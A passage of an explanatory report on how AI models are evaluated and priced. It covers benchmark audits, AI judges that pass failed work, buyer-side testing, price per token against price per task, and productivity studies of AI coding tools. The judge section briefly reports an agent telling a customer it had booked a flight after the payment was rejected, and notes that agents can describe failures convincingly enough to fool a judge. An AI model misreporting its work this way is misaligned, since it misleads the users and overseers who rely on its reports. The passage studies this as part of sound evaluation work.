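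The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other companies' models. A customer who will use OpenAI's own tools may care more about 99.9 percent, but that figure isn't comparable with a competitor's score on the standard harness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the AI safety non-profit CAIS, documents the hardware used for its tests because hardware can affect scores. CAIS also checked its setup by reproducing a score that OpenAI had reported for one of OpenAI's models.

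### Judges that pass failures

Many tasks have no automatic test, and paying people to grade thousands of answers is expensive, so developers often have a second AI model grade the answers instead. The best way to check the second model is to have it grade work whose outcome is already known.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, did this with records of an AI agent handling requests from simulated customers of shops and airlines. A database showed whether the agent had done what the customer needed, but the judge saw only the conversation and the agent's actions. A judge with generic instructions passed the agent in one case where the booking system had rejected a payment and the agent told the customer that it had made the booking.

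The researchers tried to improve the instructions automatically. A model read cases the judge had got wrong, with the correct verdicts, and rewrote the grading criteria. The researchers kept the new version if it did at least as well on a separate set of cases. They then tested the judges on 62 new cases, 52 of which were failures.

| Judge | Failures passed (of 52) | Successes passed (of 10) | Accuracy |
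|---|---|---|---|
| Generic instructions | 9 | 2 | 73% |
| Rewritten instructions | 6 | 2 | 77% |
| Generic instructions with four examples | 17 | 3 | 61% |
| Fail every case | 0 | 0 | 84% |

The rewritten version passed six failures, compared with nine for the generic one. That is a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half. The difference is only three cases and could easily be chance. On a second set of tasks, involving online shopping, the count improved from 23 to 22 out of 47.

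The table supports a stronger conclusion about all of these judges, which is that they were nearly useless for comparing agents. If p is an agent's true success rate, s is the share of successes that the judge passes and f is the share of failures that it passes, then

judged success rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

When the true success rate rises, the judged rate therefore rises by only s − f times as much. For the generic judge, s is 0.2 and f is about 0.17. An agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time would get a judged rate of about 18 percent, and one that succeeds 80 percent of the time would get about 19 percent. The estimate of s rests on only ten successes, so these numbers are rough. The judge was also a small model, with 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do much better.

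A generally accurate judge can still favor the worse agent if that agent's failures are more convincing. Suppose a judge passes 95 percent of successes. Agent A succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the judge passes 5 percent of its failures. Agent B succeeds 55 percent of the time, but describes its failures so confidently that the judge passes 25 percent of them. The judge gives A a success rate of 59 percent and B a rate of 63.5 percent. An analyst should therefore measure, separately for each agent, how often the judge passes failures.

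### What a benchmark is supposed to measure

A benchmark with sound tests and honest reporting can still have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. About half aimed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, whose definition is vague or disputed. Two benchmarks of "reasoning" may therefore rank the same models differently even if neither contains a mistake.

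Only 16 percent of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, though small differences in score are often due to chance. If two models each answer a separate set of 100 questions and score 80 and 75 percent, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points.

The review counts weaknesses in how researchers design and report benchmarks, but not how often these weaknesses led anyone to choose a worse model. Academic benchmarks may also differ from the few that developers advertise.

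In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) use OpenAI's first audit and the Arena study to dismiss benchmark scores as evidence that AI is becoming generally capable. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination. But the main fault OpenAI's first audit found was that tests rejected correct answers, which makes models look less capable than they are. The audits give good reason to distrust a particular score, but they are weak evidence about what models can or can't do.

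### What a flawed benchmark is good for

METR says its results do not mean that benchmarks are uninformative or that people shouldn't use them to compare models. Its benchmark had suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. In METR's first study, the model passed the tests 38 percent of the time on 18 new tasks, which took people 1.3 hours on average. With so few tasks the margin of error was 19 points, but the result is about what the benchmark predicted. The benchmark was a poor predictor of whether the model would produce code that maintainers would accept.

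The usual alternative to a benchmark is somebody's impression after trying a few tasks. Suppose model A would succeed on 70 percent of a company's tasks and model B on 60 percent. If an employee gives each model ten different tasks, B scores higher about 24 percent of the time and ties with A about 17 percent.

Suppose the company instead uses a benchmark of 500 similar tasks, 16 percent of which are so faulty that neither model can pass them. The expected scores fall to 58.8 and 50.4 percent, but B scores higher less than 1 percent of the time. A large test with many faults can be better than a small test with none, provided that the faults affect both models alike.

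Faults that affect every model equally do more harm when a decision depends on the score itself than when it depends on how models rank. A buyer mainly needs to know which model is better, so it may not matter if both scores are 10 points too low. A developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release compares its score with a fixed threshold, and a score 10 points too low could lead to the wrong decision. OpenAI uses its evaluations to inform decisions about safety and release, so accurate scores matter more to it than to most buyers.

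Outsiders can also inspect a public benchmark in a way they can't inspect an employee's impression, which is another advantage of using one. OpenAI's engineers found faulty tests because they could read them, and METR was able to show patches to maintainers because Epoch AI had kept them.

### A check for a buyer

A company can start with public scores and then test the leading models on its own work. In a hypothetical example, a software company wants a model to fix bugs in its code and has narrowed the choice to A, which scores 78 percent on a public benchmark, and B, which scores 74 percent.

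The company draws 100 tasks at random from the faults its programmers fixed in the past few months. Recent private tasks are unlikely to have been in either model's training data, and drawing them at random prevents anyone from choosing tasks that suit a favourite. Both models attempt every task, using the harness the company would use in practice and without access to the programmers' fixes. The company's reviewers then decide whether they would accept each patch, without knowing which model wrote it. They also review some of the original human patches, as METR's maintainers did, to find out how strict they are.

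| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 78% | 74% |
| Company's tasks, automatic tests | 72% | 70% |
| Company's tasks, accepted by reviewers | 46% | 60% |

The automatic tests give the same order as the benchmark, but the reviewers prefer B. If the company wants patches it can use without further work, it should choose B.

Before it does, it should check that the reversal isn't due to chance. Both models attempted the same tasks, so only the tasks where they got different verdicts matter. Suppose the reviewers accepted both patches on 38 tasks, neither on 32, only A's on 8, and only B's on 22. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would happen less than 2 percent of the time.

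A simple formula helps to decide how many tasks to use. If d is the share of tasks on which the models get different verdicts and n is the number of tasks, then

margin of error on the difference ≈ 2 × √(d/n)

Here d is 0.3 and n is 100, so B's 14-point lead has a margin of error of about 11 points. With 25 tasks the margin would be 22 points, and the same lead would be weak evidence that B is better. A company that can run only 25 tasks should probably depart from the benchmark's ranking only if its own results are very lopsided.

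To save time, METR had maintainers review mainly the patches that had passed the tests and assumed that the rest would fail review. The company could do the same with its 200 patches, but it should also review perhaps 20 that failed the tests, in case the tests reject good work from one model more often than from the other. If it uses an AI judge for some of the reviewing, it should first test the judge on patches from both models that its programmers already know are bad.

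The reviewers should also record how long each rejected patch would take to fix. If most of A's rejected patches need only two minutes' work and most of B's have to be rewritten, A could be the better choice despite its lower acceptance rate.

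## Price and productivity ratios for AI, 2025–2026

After a company chooses an AI model, its managers often judge whether it is worth the money by an efficiency ratio, such as dollars per million tokens or code changes per programmer. RAND's economists showed that such ratios can mislead unless the numerator or denominator is fixed, and with AI both tend to change. A newer model may need ten times as many tokens for the same job, and a programmer who produces twice as many changes may leave colleagues with twice as many to check.

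### Price per token and price per task

AI companies mostly charge by the token, and the price per token has fallen sharply. According to a Stanford report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

But a customer's bill also depends on how many tokens the model uses:

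token cost of an attempt = tokens used × price per token

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and customers give them harder tasks because the models can now do them. In the invented example below, a company uses AI models to fix bugs, and a programmer checks each attempt, which costs $15.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
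| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Token cost per attempt | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Attempts that succeed | 20% | 80% |
| Token cost per bug fixed | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Cost per bug fixed, with checking | $76.00 | $19.25 |

The new model costs 80 percent less per token, twice as much per attempt and half as much per bug fixed. The cost per bug fixed, in the last row, matters most to the company, and the price of tokens hardly affects it. If the new model's tokens were free, each fixed bug would still cost $18.75. If the company starts giving the new model larger jobs that take two million tokens each, its token bill for the same number of jobs will rise tenfold, even if the price per token doesn't change.

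Price per token is a sound basis for choosing between two suppliers of the same model, which should use about as many tokens on either service. It isn't enough to determine which of two different models is cheaper to use, because they may need different numbers of tokens for the same task. Epoch AI describes a model that used 43 million tokens to reach a certain score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. A later model reached the same score with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost, even though each token was more expensive.

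Tokens from a single model also differ in price. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of AI agents' programming work at Kimi K3's list prices. At low reasoning effort, text that the model had already processed made up 90 percent of the tokens but 27 percent of the cost, while the model's output made up less than 4 percent of the tokens but 54 percent of the cost. An output token therefore cost about 50 times as much as a reused one, so an average price per token is of little use to a buyer whose work has a different mix of tokens.

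A single trial run is not enough to determine these ratios either. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents' token use varies widely between tasks and between runs, and that using more tokens did not bring more success.

### How fast prices are falling

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with tokens by pricing whole benchmark runs. For models on sale between April 2024 and November 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens each one used by its price per token at the time. They then estimated how fast the price of a run fell for a given score, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

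| Benchmark | Annual fall in price at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A factor below 1 means that prices rose, so the programming data, which come from only 13 price records, are consistent with no fall in price.

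Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can be true. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best result costs ten times as much as before. A company whose needs stay the same can expect its costs to fall, but one that always buys the best model may see them rise.

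Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen even faster, by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. In one of their comparisons, reported in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the cost of reaching a particular score on GPQA Diamond fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 per question in under 18 months. The estimate assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough. Real customers don't, partly because they would have to test each new model, and benchmark prices don't include that work. Emberson and Roodman also warn that developers may train models specifically for the benchmarks.

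Redwood Research argues that rising costs per task are less worrying than they look, because models are doing longer tasks. It estimates that the best models do tasks at the limit of their ability for about 3 percent of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen. If a model goes from doing $100 jobs for $3 to doing $1,000 jobs for $30, its cost per task rises tenfold but is still 3 percent of the human cost. Longer tasks explain less of what Gundlach and colleagues found, because their benchmark questions stayed the same, although the best models were solving harder questions within that set.

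The 3 percent figure also excludes the cost of checking. Redwood's "limit of their ability" means tasks that a model completes half the time, so someone has to check each attempt. Suppose that each attempt costs 3 percent of what a person would charge and checking it costs another 20 percent. With two attempts for every success, a finished task costs 46 percent of the person's price. That is still a saving, but much more than a company would have budgeted if it had counted only the 3 percent.

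### A price index that depends on the benchmarks

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) examines how fast prices have fallen across the whole market, not only for the cheapest adequate model. The simplest method is to track each model's price over time. Prices measured this way fell only about 7 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, because companies seldom change the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

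Zhu combined scores from many benchmarks into one scale of capability and estimated how the price of a given capability changed. This price index fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. Half of the total fall came in two months when important new models went on sale, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

Part of this estimate depends on benchmarks that may be contaminated. Zhu flagged six of them and rebuilt the scale without them. The new scale ranked the models almost exactly as before, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but under one of Zhu's three methods the estimated annual fall in price shrank from 59 percent to 32 percent. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, and those differences can change even when the ranking stays nearly the same.

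Zhu's figures are much lower than those of Gundlach and Epoch AI, partly because Zhu averages over all models on sale. But even the lowest price above a fixed level of capability fell by only 37 or 57 percent a year in Zhu's data, depending on the level, whereas a fivefold fall is 80 percent. The studies also cover different periods, and Zhu's main index measures price per token and does not account for how many tokens a model uses.

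Zhu also tried to calculate a price index per completed task. Three versions, each covering different months, show a fall of 38 percent a year, a rise of 36 percent and a rise of 120 percent, and all are statistically compatible with no change. The main difficulty is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn a result for price per task that appeared in an earlier version of the paper. There is good evidence that achieving a fixed benchmark score has become much cheaper, but Zhu's data are not enough to tell whether completing a task has.

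### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which takes effect when somebody merges it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a ratio of 2.09.

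A public target gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, so He and colleagues checked for this and found that the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61. The number of pull requests that added features or fixed bugs also grew faster than the total. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Output barely changed when the company announced the target. Each developer's output rose when they began to use AI and kept rising for months.

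AI probably didn't cause the whole increase, because other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is a gain of 46 percent at the level of use in April 2026. Other methods gave an average gain since adoption of 14 to 42 percent. The company was an unusually favourable case, with no limit on spending on AI tools. AI raised output by 44 percent in its newer code, but in code from before 2022 the estimated gain was only 12 percent and could have been chance.

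Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The second figure leaves out salaries. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month (an invented figure), a pull request cost about $708 in early 2025 and $358 in April 2026, including Claude Code. Even if the tool cost several times as much, the company would still pay less per pull request than in early 2025.

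That calculation values every pull request equally. He and colleagues say plainly that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

### Who checks the extra code

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were writing them, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company coped largely by using AI reviewers.

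| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers still merged most pull requests, though the share fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that undid an earlier change did not rise. But a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient, and neither figure reflects unnoticed defects or code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers recommend that companies with output targets also set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly.

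When a manager judges developers individually, the time colleagues spend reviewing their code is a spillover that the individual figures leave out. Suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 40, and each takes a colleague half an hour to review. The developer's figure doubles, while colleagues spend ten more hours a month on review. The ratio for the whole company is safer because its payroll includes reviewers' time. That ratio could help managers decide how many reviewers they need, but it is a poor basis for deciding whom to promote.

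Public projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of the pull requests that AI agents wrote in popular code repositories, though maintainers may have read some of these without leaving a comment. Reviewing AI-written code may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of human review. At He's company, AI-authored pull requests needed no more rounds than others, but they took about 20 percent longer from first review to merging.

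### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers' commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40 percent with tools that complete a line of code, by 140 percent once interactive agents were added, and by 180 percent with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent and the number of releases by 30 percent. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not increase.

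Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and release it, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a standard economic formula with this elasticity and equal weights,

output = [½ × (AI effort)⁻³ + ½ × (human effort)⁻³]^(−1/3)

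If both inputs start at 1 and AI effort rises by 180 percent to 2.8, output rises by only 24 percent. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by no more than 26 percent. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows how a large gain in one part of a job can produce a modest gain in the whole.

Releases measure results better than commits do, but counting them still gives a trivial update the same weight as a major product. Total usage can miss improvements because people have only so many hours to spend on apps. If a better app takes users from a worse one, those users are better off but total usage stays the same. Release and usage data therefore support the conclusion that commits greatly overstate how much more software reaches people, but they don't show that the extra software is worthless.

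### Developers who felt faster

In a randomised trial between February and June 2025, METR measured how long experienced open-source developers took to finish tasks rather than how much they produced. They took about 20 percent longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. A company that surveys its programmers about time saved may therefore get the wrong answer even if everyone replies honestly.

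The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people working on code they knew well. It fits the small gain that He and colleagues found in older code, and doesn't contradict larger gains elsewhere.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part rather than work without AI. Their absence probably made the estimated benefit too small. Suppose AI cuts a ten-hour task to six hours for half of all developers and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 20 percent, but the study's estimate would be zero if the first half refused to join.

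Time per task also becomes harder to interpret when a developer can start an AI agent on one task and work on another. The first task may take longer from start to finish but need less of the developer's attention. A company that needs an urgent fix cares about the total time, while one with a long backlog cares more about how much attention each task takes.

### The share of code that AI writes

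Companies including Google and Anthropic have publicised how much of their own code AI writes. This share measures how a company produces code and is weak evidence of what the company gains from it.

Suppose a programmer who used to write 1,000 lines a week now writes 200 and leaves the other 800 to an AI tool. A second programmer still writes 1,000 lines, and the tool adds 4,000 more. AI writes 80 percent of the code in both cases, but the first programmer may have gained free time, while the second has five times as much code to maintain. The share can also rise because the tool uses 800 lines where a person would have used 300.

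At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90 percent of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored by the end of the period. If these had all been additional to what people were already writing, output would have risen about tenfold. It roughly doubled, so many of them must have replaced pull requests that people would have written themselves.

The gap is wider still in public code. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a program that recognises AI-written code to examine more than 30 million commits. It estimates that AI writes 29 percent of US developers' Python functions (small units of a program), and that this has raised their quarterly output of code by 3.6 percent. Some developers may have spent the time they saved on other things, which neither number would measure.

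The share of code written by AI is more useful for managing risk. A company whose code comes mostly from AI should plan for its supplier raising prices or going offline, and decide which changes a person has to read before they take effect.
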